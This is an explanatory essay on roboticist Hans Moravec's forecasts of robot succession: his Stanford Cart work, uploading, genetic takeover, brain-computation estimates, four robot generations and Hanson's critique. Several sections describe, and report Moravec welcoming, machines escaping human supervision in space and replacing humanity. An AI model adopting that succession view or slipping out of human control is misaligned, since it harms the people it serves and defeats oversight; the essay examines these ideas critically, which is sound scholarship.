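# Hans Moravec on Robot Successors and Darwinian Competition among Machine Minds

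## Who Hans Moravec is and what his books predict

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Outside robotics he is best known for two books about what intelligent machines would do to the human species, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). He predicted that robots would match human intelligence by about 2040, and that they would take over the world's work, spread into space and eventually replace humanity as the main bearers of civilisation. This outcome is called succession, and Moravec welcomed it. He called the machines mind children because he saw them as offspring of human culture instead of human genes, and he thought people would want them to go further than their parents.

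Hans Moravec spent his first years in Austria and grew up in Montreal, where at ten he built a robot from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*. In 1971 he went to Stanford University for a doctorate. One of his two advisers was John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. He moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1980, directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005, and in 2003 co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes industrial vehicles that steer by camera. His forecasts were a sideline to this work and rely heavily on it.

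### The cart that took five hours

At Stanford, Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle with a television camera that a large computer steered by remote control. The cart rolled about a metre, stopped, and took nine pictures from slightly different positions. The program picked out distinctive points, compared the pictures to judge how far away each point was, added the points to its map, planned a path round obstacles, and sent the cart forward again. Moravec reported in his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), that each cycle took ten to fifteen minutes. A 20-metre course took about five hours. He could test the system only when few other people wanted the computer, on some weekend mornings and some nights between two and six.

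Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, though Moravec had to stop the second because the battery was failing. Outdoors, the cart drove into a cardboard icosahedron, which he moved aside by hand. The program always detected chairs, but it missed obstacles of clean white cardboard half the time because they had too little surface detail to track. It also ran so slowly that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves, and it tended to choose shadow edges as landmarks.

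This experience put Moravec at odds with McCarthy, who held that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Two decades later, in the *Preface* (1998) to *Robot*, Moravec recalled that the Stanford machine needed seconds to touch every point in a single image, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He compared computer vision programs with the nerve cells of the retina and concluded that computers were too weak by a factor of up to a million.

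Two habits of his later forecasting follow from this. He predicted when human-level machines would arrive by extrapolating the price of computing power, without waiting for a theory of thought. He also expected machine intelligence to develop from seeing and moving, as animal intelligence had, with robots leading and pure reasoning programs joining late. In his essay *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that the first reasoning programs had performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often did worse than a six-month-old child.

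### The argument of 1978

Moravec began writing about the consequences before the cart worked. A draft from July 1976 and *Intelligent Machines* (1977) led to two essays that he finished in 1978. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* appeared in the February 1979 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*. The other, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, appeared in January 1982 in an anthology edited by Jerry Pournelle.

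Both essays open with animals. Octopuses, birds and mammals independently evolved fairly high intelligence from a remote common ancestor that had little or none, and Moravec took this as evidence that intelligence requires no improbable leap. The evidence is good for moderate intelligence but weaker for human intelligence, since, as he conceded in *Analog*, no other species has developed a technological culture.

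Moravec argues that machines merely as clever as people would cost less to make and maintain, would work tirelessly, and could go where people cannot live. They could also engineer their own successors, so machines would go on to surpass human ability. Societies compete, and those that expand fastest come to dominate, so a society that refused such machines would lose to one that used them. In space, communities with few people and many machines have the advantage because keeping people alive there is expensive. He concludes that the ratio of people to machines falls towards zero, and that a descendant of human culture "but not our genes" inherits the universe.

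That last step shows that humans would become a smaller share of the population, but not that they would disappear. Suppose that a human population doubles every fifty years and a machine population every five. After fifty years there are about a thousand times as many machines, and people make up a much smaller share of the total even though their number has doubled. In *The Endless Frontier* Moravec granted that people would not necessarily become fewer. To conclude that they would disappear, he needed further premises about who controls the resources that people live on, and he supplied those only later.

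In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec also described the rivalry between nations. If the United States alone halted technological development, he wrote, it would fall to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners. If all humanity halted, some virus or asteroid would eventually wipe it out.

Both essays are based on a comparison with biology. Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary, and those traits affect survival or reproduction. In a lawn, for example, some dandelions hold their flowers high and others low, and their seedlings resemble them. The mower cuts off the tall flowers before they can set seed, so after enough summers most of the dandelions are short, although nobody bred them and no single plant shrank.

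Dandelions inherit through genes, but the definition would fit firms, customs or computer programs equally well if all three ingredients were present. Moravec declared that societies and economies are as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as organisms are. He gave reasons why automated societies would outgrow the rest, and took it more or less for granted that societies hand down whatever made them grow. He also expected intelligent design to replace random mutation. In *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from *Mind Children*, he wrote that culture would break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots". He nevertheless went on describing competition among the machines. The two claims are compatible because selection does not require variation to arise by chance. Rival designers can produce the variants, and competition can still sort them. Much of his forecast depends on the harder question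 of whether competition would sort them in the way he supposed.

### The robot surgeon

Moravec offered readers who did not want to be left behind (the "egomaniacs among us", as he put it in *Analog*) a way to join the machines by transferring their minds into computers. He called this process, also known as uploading, transmigration or downloading. He explained it with a story that appears in both 1978 essays and at greatest length in *After Life*.

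Moravec imagines a patient lying awake on an operating table, with their skull open and an empty computer beside them. A robot surgeon measures the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that reproduces its behaviour. The patient can hold down a button to replace the living tissue with the simulation, and release it to switch back. They should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the replaced tissue, and moves on to the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the old body dies, and the patient, who has stayed conscious throughout, has a new body.

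Moravec had the idea before he wrote the essays. In high school, he asked a classmate at what point humanness would disappear if a brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts, as Charles Platt recounts in *Superhumanism*, an October 1995 profile in *Wired*.

The story is persuasive because the procedure is gradual, so the patient never seems to die. But the button is a weaker test than it seems, because the patient will report no difference as long as the simulation passes on the same signals as the tissue did, whatever has happened to the patient's experience. Moravec's conclusion that the mind itself has moved depends on his prior view that the essence of a person is information, which any suitable machine can hold.

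If that view is right, the uploaded patient can think a thousand times faster, travel as a radio or laser signal, keep backup copies, run as several people at once and merge memories with others. Moravec did not think anyone would stay the same person for long under these conditions. People would replace their own skills and memories with better ones from other minds, and in *After Life* he expected them to end up remembering mostly what had happened to somebody else.

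### Two books and the essays between them

Moravec decided to redo his estimates and expand the 1978 material into a book, *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. In *Analog* he had wanted someone to spend billions of dollars on computers for possibly one humanlike machine. Now he plotted about a hundred data points on past computers and forecast humanlike performance in a $10,000 personal computer in forty years. He was as blunt as before about humanity's future, describing a "postbiological" world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Judging from *After Life*, the book also added a commercial route to that world, which the early essays lacked. In *After Life*, general-purpose robots start in factories, grow cheap enough for households, and then acquire learning and something like imagination because customers will pay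 for them.

Moravec worked out the timetable in essays over the next six years. In *The Universal Robot* he divided the development of a mass-produced general-purpose machine into four stages of about a decade each. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he assigned each stage a level of computing power and a class of animal, from reptile to human, and extended the forecast to a time when machine activity has turned "coarse physical nature" into thought. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) cover much of the same material. He was also writing a second book, then called *The Age of Mind*, which he discussed in Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. The book's main additions were a paid retirement for the whole human race and a fuller account of life among the machines in space. Bantam had scheduled it for early 1994, but when Platt visited him,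 Moravec was looking for a publisher.

Oxford University Press eventually published the second book as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. It went on sale in November 1998, so 1998 is the correct date, although some sources give 1999. Kirkus Reviews (1998) gave the publication date as November 1, and a reader posting as GBurch1 (1998), in *BOOK*, was describing its contents to a mailing list by November 25. The library catalogue entry for *Robot* gives 1999, as does Case (2000) in his review, *Progress in Robotics*.

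GBurch1 found that the book contained the basic ideas of *Mind Children*, with more detail on the four generations of robots, a personal history of the field at the front and a good deal of physics at the back. Moravec now expected humanlike competence in a $1,000 computer in forty years, or about 2038. *After Life* had assumed that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. On that trend, the $10,000 machine predicted for 2028 should have cost $1,000 by about 2035, so the forecast had slipped by about three years in ten. In the preface, Moravec attributed the change to a slightly higher estimate of the difficulty, partly offset by faster growth in computer power. He also admitted a large miss on household robots. The ones he had hoped for did not exist because the first commercial mobile robots had found no customers and the companies behind them had failed.

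### The scenario from beginning to end

Moravec gave Platt the whole forecast in about an hour and said it had at least a 50 percent chance of coming true. The forecast starts with the universal robot, a machine that runs different programs for different physical jobs, as a games console runs different cartridges. The first generation, around 2010, would clean bathrooms and repair cars. The second, around 2020, would learn from its own successes and failures. The third, around 2030, would try out actions in an internal model of the world before performing them. The fourth would add humanlike reasoning, and by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people.

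Meanwhile, companies automate from the bottom up, starting with assembly lines, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management. A corporation then consists entirely of robots. It still competes with other corporations, and it obeys the law and pays taxes because its human makers programmed it to.

The taxes pay for human retirement. As automation takes away jobs, governments gradually lower the pension age until people qualify at birth, and everyone lives on a lifelong income from industries in which nobody works. When Platt objected that the arrangement looked unstable, Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them, and that this design work would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

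Companies would send robots into space for ordinary business reasons. Robots need no air, the asteroids hold plenty of ore, and nobody regulates pollution or safety there. A company would send a small seed colony, which would use local materials and sunlight to build more robots and whatever else it needed. Sooner or later a parent company on Earth would go bankrupt, leaving its research division in space unsupervised. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected competition to make these machines evolve far faster than the tame ones on Earth. Post-biological humans with greatly enlarged minds would also live in space. Blair reports that Moravec called them Exes.

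In the last stage, the wild machines run short of unclaimed matter and sunlight. Moravec expected little fighting, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can take the remains. The machines that think best with a given amount of matter have the advantage, so the machines convert themselves into ever finer and denser computers. Those in the interior, surrounded by others, give up almost all physical activity. The region becomes what Moravec called cyberspace, where matter has been reorganised into computers and minds live as software.

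Moravec's account of the ending varied. In *The Universal Robot* he imagined production moving off the planet and leaving Earth as a nature preserve, subsidised from space, where meek humans stay on. When he later spoke to Platt, he described the cyberspace expanding back towards Earth. He did not think humanity would last long once it arrived, though he expected the takeover to be swift and painless. The machines would take an interest in their own origins and could recreate human civilisation in simulation, down to the atoms, using very little of their resources. Moravec refused to call the outcome a demise. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

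## Genetic takeover and the inheritance of culture

Moravec's claim that robots would continue humanity, as children continue their parents, rests on the idea of genetic takeover, which comes from research into the origin of life. In a genetic takeover, a new carrier of heredity develops with the help of an older one and then replaces it. Graham Cairns-Smith, an organic chemist at the University of Glasgow, thought this had happened among the ancestors of all living things. As Leslie Mullen recounts in *Life's Crystal Code*, he suggested in the 1960s that clay crystals were the first genetic material and that organic molecules later stopped depending on them. Moravec thought human culture was about to become independent of DNA in the same way.

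### How clay could give way to DNA

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of small units called nucleotides. In *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life* (1985), Cairns-Smith argued that unguided chemistry could not have supplied nucleotides. He counted fourteen major hurdles in making them, allowed ten small operations for each (mixing, heating, pouring off), and gave every operation a one-in-six chance of happening correctly by accident. The odds of success are then the same as those of throwing 140 sixes in a row, or one in a number with 109 digits. The exact figure means little, since he chose the one-in-six chance himself, but the underlying point is serious. Natural selection can overcome such odds because it keeps each success and builds on it, but it needs organisms that already inherit something. Cairns-Smith concluded that earlier organisms did not need nucleotides and evolved the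 ability to make them.

His candidates were clay minerals, which grow from solution as tiny layered crystals. If a crystal has an irregular pattern in its layers, new growth copies that pattern, and pieces break off and start crystals elsewhere, then the pattern is inherited. The pattern can also affect survival. In the pores of a sandstone, densely packed crystals block the flow of water, which cuts off their supply of dissolved minerals, and they stop growing. Looser crystals let the water through, keep growing, and shed fragments that seed other rocks.

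The takeover begins when some of these clay organisms use sunlight to make organic molecules that help them. Oxalic acid, for instance, keeps aluminium dissolved, which helps clay to form. Chains resembling RNA come later. Cairns-Smith guessed that they spread as building material, because the segments of a chain lock together, and that their ability to copy themselves was an accident. Once different chains have different effects on the organism, it has two systems of heredity. The organic system depends on the clay for a long time, while it acquires a genetic code, enzymes and membranes. Only then can organisms live without clay. These outcompete the clay organisms because carbon compounds hold together better in water and allow much smaller machinery.

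Cairns-Smith explained genetic takeover by comparing it to an arch and a rope. The stones in an arch depend on one another, so a builder who lays them one at a time needs scaffolding, then removes it at the end. The molecules of a modern cell also depend on one another, which suggested to him that something had once supported them. The rope shows how a line of descent can survive a complete change of material. As hemp fibres end one by one, sisal fibres replace them, and the rope stays continuous even though its far end contains no hemp.

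### Genes, culture and machines

Moravec presented his version in September 1987 at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, and published it as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989). He makes the same argument at the start of *Mind Children*. In his version, human genes correspond to the clay, culture to the nucleic acids, and machines to the enzymes and membranes that finally let the nucleic acids do without clay.

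Genes first built nervous systems that could learn. Moravec calls learning a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try something new without growing a new body each time. Animals that taught by example, and later people who used language, could then pass on what they had learned. Printing sped this up, and more and more of what people inherit now lies outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. But culture still depends completely on human bodies. In Moravec's account, this dependence ends when machines know enough to handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Human DNA is then "out of a job", because culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

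He also thought that people had something to gain. A person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, while most of what the person has learned dies. *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), Brad Leithauser's *New Yorker* review of the book, quotes Moravec's description of people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture". Moravec's takeover therefore has willing helpers, unlike the one in the clay story, in which no organism wanted anything.

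The rope analogy, however, supports less continuity than Moravec needed. It guarantees an unbroken line of descent, but not that any particular trait will survive. Machines might start with all of human culture and then drop any part that was of no use to them, as organic organisms dropped the clay. Whether people should still regard such machines as their children is a question of value, and an account of how genetic takeover works cannot answer it.

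### Memes and tools

In a better-known account of cultural evolution, people remain the carriers of culture. *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976) introduced the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. Memes compete for time and attention in human brains, and one can spread even when it does nothing for its carriers' genes. Dawkins's example is priestly celibacy. A gene for it would normally die out, but the custom can flourish if unmarried priests have more time to recruit boys to the priesthood. The custom still depends on other people having children, as every meme does, because memes live in human brains.

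In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins noted that memes could also live in computers. Computer viruses were copying themselves from machine to machine, and had infected his own hard disc twice in a year. He had already considered a takeover led by computers that would leave DNA far behind, in a passage of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that Tim Tyler quotes on his web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith*. But a virus copies only information. It cannot make the computer it runs on, and would disappear with the last computer if people stopped building them. Moravec's threshold requires machines to reproduce the hardware as well.

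This also separates a takeover from ordinary tool use. In *Escape Velocity* (1998), the first chapter of *Robot*, Moravec pairs pictures of a stone axe and a microprocessor to show how far culture has outrun biology. Yet neither object makes copies of itself. People copy the axe, improve it and replace it when it breaks, and a tool can become far more powerful while still depending on people to do this.

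Moravec's argument requires only that machines can receive, use and hand on what people know. It does not depend on memes existing as distinct units, so it is not weakened by Dawkins's admission that he was unsure how accurately people copy ideas. Whether the later changes among machines would still be Darwinian is a separate question.

### The standing of the clay hypothesis

Nobody has shown that clay ever worked as genetic material. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in a passage of *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that Tyler reproduces, accept that clay crystals multiply and that some would survive better than others. They reject the hypothesis because no one had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay, and because even evolving clay might never have become complex enough to make RNA. A later review, *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life*, finds that experiments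 have not supported the scenario. One published result appeared to support it but could not be replicated. Researchers still consider a smaller role for clay, as a surface on which organic molecules may have linked up, which would not require heredity in the clay.

The idea of a genetic takeover does not depend on clay. The most popular hypothesis about early life is the RNA world, in which RNA stored information and did the chemical work of the cell before DNA and proteins existed. *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, a computer simulation study, treats the arrival of DNA as a genetic takeover. So Moravec could have replaced his example with a better-supported one.

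It would have suggested a different ending, though. RNA stopped being the main store of heredity, but every living cell still uses it to carry genetic messages and build proteins. Even Cairns-Smith thought it quite possible that simple clay organisms are still forming all around us, unrecognised. A takeover does not have to exterminate the old carrier, which may survive in a lesser role or in places where the new one does not compete with it. If human beings were to disappear, the cause would have to be something besides the takeover itself, such as competition for the same resources.

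### Culture on a leash

Some theorists of gene-culture evolution, the study of how the two kinds of inheritance affect each other, deny that culture could break away from the genes. Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". Rogers (1988) sets out the reasoning in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* Natural selection produced the human capacity for culture, and would alter or destroy it if what people learned from one another tended to leave them with fewer surviving descendants. Culture should therefore serve the genes on the whole.

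Rogers tested this on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, whose environment switches unpredictably between two states that reward different behaviour. Some snerdwumps work out for themselves which behaviour pays. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which costs nothing but may give them out-of-date information. In his worked example, a snerdwump that merely guesses has an average fitness of 1, and one that behaves correctly has a fitness of 2. Working out the answer costs 0.9, so independent learners end up with 1.1. In each generation there is an 80 percent chance of a disturbance that makes old information worthless. A lone copier surrounded by independent learners therefore has a 20 percent chance of useful information and an average fitness of 1.2. Copiers do better, so they multiply. But the more of them there are, the more they copy from other copiers and the staler their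 information gets. If *p* is the proportion of copiers, their fitness is

1 + 0.2(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.2*p*)

This falls to 1.1 when about 56 percent of the population are copiers, and selection stops there. The snerdwumps have evolved a culture, but their average fitness is the same as it was when none of them copied.

The example refutes the claim that culture must benefit a species because selection produced it. Selection still limits culture, however, because if copiers rise above 56 percent, they do worse than independent learners and their numbers fall. Rogers concluded that biology may constrain some human behaviour strongly and other behaviour hardly at all. El Mouden and colleagues later defended the stronger view that culture can never become completely independent of the genes, because selection makes people choosier about what they learn when culture works against their genes.

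All these arguments rely on the same feedback. People differ genetically in how they learn, and those who learn harmful things leave fewer descendants, so the next generation learns differently. A machine that takes its design from another machine has no human genes for this process to act on. Selection might make people extremely wary of machine culture without affecting what machines learn from one another.

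Tyler made a similar objection in 2014 on his blog, On Memetics. He pointed out that selection presumably favoured dodos that avoided extinction, yet dodos still went extinct. He also compared culture to a parasite. A parasite that kills off its only host species risks dying out itself, but one with several host species can survive the loss of one. He cited bird malaria and birdpox, which probably wiped out many of Hawaii's native birds in the late nineteenth century. Computers are a second host for culture. Tyler is right that the leash argument cannot rule out a takeover. Wilson still held in 2012 that robots were unlikely to replace human intelligence, but that view needs some other support.

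Culture's speed weakens the hold of genes over it even while people remain its only hosts. In 2025 Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued in the journal *BioScience* that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. The Genetic Literacy Project, in *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025), quotes Waring as saying that humanity is in the middle of a great evolutionary transition. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick reasons that cultural evolution outpaces biological evolution in the long run, and that most intelligence in the universe may therefore be artificial. Speed alone does not support that conclusion, because culture has changed faster than genes for thousands of years, and throughout that time a culture that killed its human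 carriers would have died with them. Culture would stop depending on people if machines could keep themselves going.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Moravec's three requirements are easier to judge in a particular industry. A factory that makes advanced computer chips is highly automated but does not yet maintain itself. Carriers on overhead tracks take silicon wafers from machine to machine through hundreds of steps, software controls each step, and few people are on the floor. But technicians still repair the equipment, and engineers have to find out why a batch has failed.

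Reproduction is much harder, because a chip factory does not make the machines inside it. The machines that print the finest circuits come from ASML in the Netherlands, and their mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Other companies supply the silicon, the purified gases and the light-sensitive coatings. These companies have their own suppliers, going back to mines and power stations, and nearly all of them use chips. Like the stones in Cairns-Smith's arch, the parts of this network depend on one another, and some of those parts are people. To reproduce without people, machines would together have to do every essential job in the network, including driving the lorries and repairing the power lines. No single robot would have to do all of these jobs, just as no single molecule in a cell makes all the others.

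Improvement is the requirement that software comes closest to meeting by itself. A program could in principle rewrite itself, get better and spread to more computers without help. But like the viruses on Dawkins's hard disc, it would still depend on people for hardware. If they stopped supplying it, the program would have to take over the rest of the network within a few years, before the existing machines wore out. No collection of machines in December 2026 could do that.

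For the same reason, the share of work that machines do is a poor measure of how close they are to the threshold. If machines did 99 of every 100 essential jobs in the network, the network would still stop without the people who did the last one. Moravec also described the threshold in terms of what machines know, but they would need physical facilities, such as mines, as well as the knowledge to run them.

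Unlike clay, which could not foresee what its organic helpers would become, people can anticipate what their machines may become. Dawkins ended his chapter on memes by arguing that foresight lets people rebel against the things that replicate through them, and Moravec wrote that humanity had acquired "partial sight" and could use it to guide evolution. The owners of a chip factory could, for example, decide to have humans keep doing some essential job, but they would have to go on paying for that decision even when a competitor had found a cheaper way.

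## From simple robots to human-level machines

To run a network of mines, factories and power stations without people, machines would have to see, handle objects, plan and solve problems about as well as people do. Moravec thought the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. He estimated the computing power of a human brain and when a cheap computer would match it, and described the robots that manufacturers could sell in the meantime.

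### What a brain is worth in computing power

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed a network that detects spots, edges and movement. The results leave through the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. In *After Life*, Moravec therefore valued the retina at

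1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

This was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

Moravec had to choose a multiplier to scale his estimate from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He settled on 10,000 as a compromise, which gives ten trillion instructions a second. A decade later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) used volume alone, which raised the figure to 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He reasoned that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, so he expected brains to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however many cells it contained.

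Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, doubted that the retina was typical. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical, but thought that relying on it could have made his estimate either too high or too low.

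Moravec also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match that, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison is weak evidence.

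Even a large error in the estimate changes the date relatively little. In the trend *After Life* describes, the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years, so the computing that a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years. A desk computer of the late 1980s fell short of Moravec's original estimate of ten trillion by a factor of a million, which is twenty doublings, or forty years. Sandberg's figure is a thousand times higher than that estimate, but it would add only about ten doublings, or twenty years.

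### Moravec's paradox

Early computers could do as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, yet they could barely find a block on a table. Moravec concluded that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain are efficiently organised for both. Nobody admires these skills, because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are bad at it, but until recently they had no competitors that made this apparent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated that a person doing long arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same neurons, rewired as arithmetic circuits, would outperform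 an early computer a millionfold.

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and the growing abilities of computers as water slowly flooding it. He put arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers had long since covered the lowlands when Deep Blue reached the foothills by playing chess.

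The reasoning that Moravec called easy was narrow. He noted that a medical diagnosis program, given the symptoms of a faulty car, would probably prescribe an antibiotic. It could follow rules about diseases without understanding what a disease was. He thought machines would gain this missing common sense from robots' experience of the physical world.

### The four generations

The table gives the dates and computing power of the four generations of universal robots in *The Age of Robots*, along with the higher computing requirements from *Rise of the Robots*, which Moravec published in December 1999.

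| Generation | Dates in the 1993 essay | Power in 1993 | Power in 1999 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 5,000 MIPS (lizard) | General-purpose seeing, moving and handling |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 100,000 MIPS (mouse) | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS (primate) | 5 million MIPS (monkey) | Trying out actions in a simulated world |
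| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS (human) | 100 million MIPS (human) | Reasoning and language |

In his 1993 essay, Moravec still put the human brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, but he gave his "human-class" robot less than a third of that. The 1999 version removed this inconsistency.

Suppose a robot has to work in a kitchen where one corner is awkwardly small. A first-generation robot fails at the same step every time, until its owner clears the corner or obtains a different program. A second-generation robot makes some false starts and then probably finds a way. Its modules send a success signal when, say, it finishes a job quickly, and a trouble signal when it hits something. The robot repeats actions that came before a success signal and avoids those that came before a trouble signal. In time it also learns to avoid the earlier steps that led to those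 troublesome actions. Moravec cautioned that if the trouble signals did not weaken as this chain grew longer, the robot could develop a crippling phobia, and that success signals could produce an equally crippling addiction.

A third-generation robot makes most of its mistakes in simulation. After falling down a simulated staircase, it can avoid the real one. It also simulates people, so a robot that has put candles on the table could explain that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. The fourth generation adds reasoning programs from the AI industry. If told that the bath is running, a fourth-generation robot works out that it will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It could also accept very general instructions, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

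At each stage the robot takes over work that supercomputers at the factory did for its predecessors: first learning, then simulation, then reasoning. The manufacturer can copy whatever the factory machines learn into every robot it sells, whereas animals have to learn individually.

### Retracing animal evolution

Moravec did not think engineers needed a theory of intelligence to build these machines. Natural intelligence had developed through a long chain of animals, each able to survive and only slightly different from the last. He reasoned that engineers could also proceed by small, useful steps and look at biological solutions when they got stuck.

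Moravec believed robots had already made some progress. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built "tortoises" that circled a lighted hutch and went in to recharge when their batteries ran low, behaviour that Moravec compared to that of bacteria. The Stanford Cart of 1980 was at the level of a slug, and his laboratory's robots of 2000 had the computing power of a guppy. He also compared the memory of large computers since 1940 with the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. The computers had grown about as much in each decade as the nervous systems had in each hundred million years, so he wrote that people were "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. The comparison shows only how fast capacity grew, since a computer with as many bits of memory as a monkey has neurons may not be able to do anything a monkey can.

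In Moravec's version of evolution, customers decide which designs survive. He expected income from factory robots to pay for small household vacuum cleaners, then for cleaning robots with arms, and then for larger machines that could tidy up, mow lawns and guard homes. Each new use would enlarge the market, and the robots' shortcomings would give manufacturers a reason to improve them. A robot that adapted too slowly would lose customers to a competitor's product.

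A robot can match a living animal and still find no buyers. Insects get by despite routinely taking lethal risks, but Moravec reported that customers rejected insect-level robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. The customers wanted six months without a mistake. A robot, unlike a lizard, also has to compete with ordinary machines and human workers. The history of animals therefore doesn't guarantee that every step toward a human-level robot will pay for itself.

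### Hanson's objection

Moravec's timetable assumes that AI improves in step with the computers available to it. As evidence, he cited the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across country.

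In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of AI. Moravec had cited progress in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing, and had chosen problems in which a program was limited by how much it knew. He said Moravec had given no reason to think that faster computers would help with those problems. He also objected that if Moravec were right, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

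Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most intelligence was unconscious and required trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He did not explain how machines would acquire that knowledge, and Hanson asked again whether faster hardware would speed up the process. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power was the limit for the time being.

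Moravec used a small model to examine the effect of dismissing most researchers and giving the rest more powerful computers. In the model, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so do their computers, which start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year. The computers reach the required 100 million MIPS in year 20. If only ten researchers remain, each with a $10 million machine, the hardware reaches that level in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

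Moravec's answer made progress depend on the number of attempts as well as machine speed. Hanson observed that the model would have to include how many attempts AI needed and what each one cost. Moravec gave only an upper limit on the number of attempts, based on evolution having produced human intelligence in no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including all the failures.

### The forecast in December 2026

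Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or roughly 100 million MIPS. The comparison with a general-purpose computer is loose, because the card reaches this speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, though detecting edges throughout an image is that kind of work. High-end desktop computers ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. A hundred-thousandfold gain in twenty-five years is one doubling every eighteen months, somewhat faster than Moravec had assumed in *After Life*.

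Robots advanced much more slowly than computer hardware. On the same trend, a desktop computer had enough power for a second-generation robot by about 2010 and for a third-generation one before 2020. Moravec had expected first-generation robots, as big as a person and able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010, but nobody was selling such a machine then or fifteen years later. A lack of computing power cannot explain that delay. Hanson was right to suspect another limit, although for robots it may have been a lack of cheap, reliable hands as much as a lack of knowledge.

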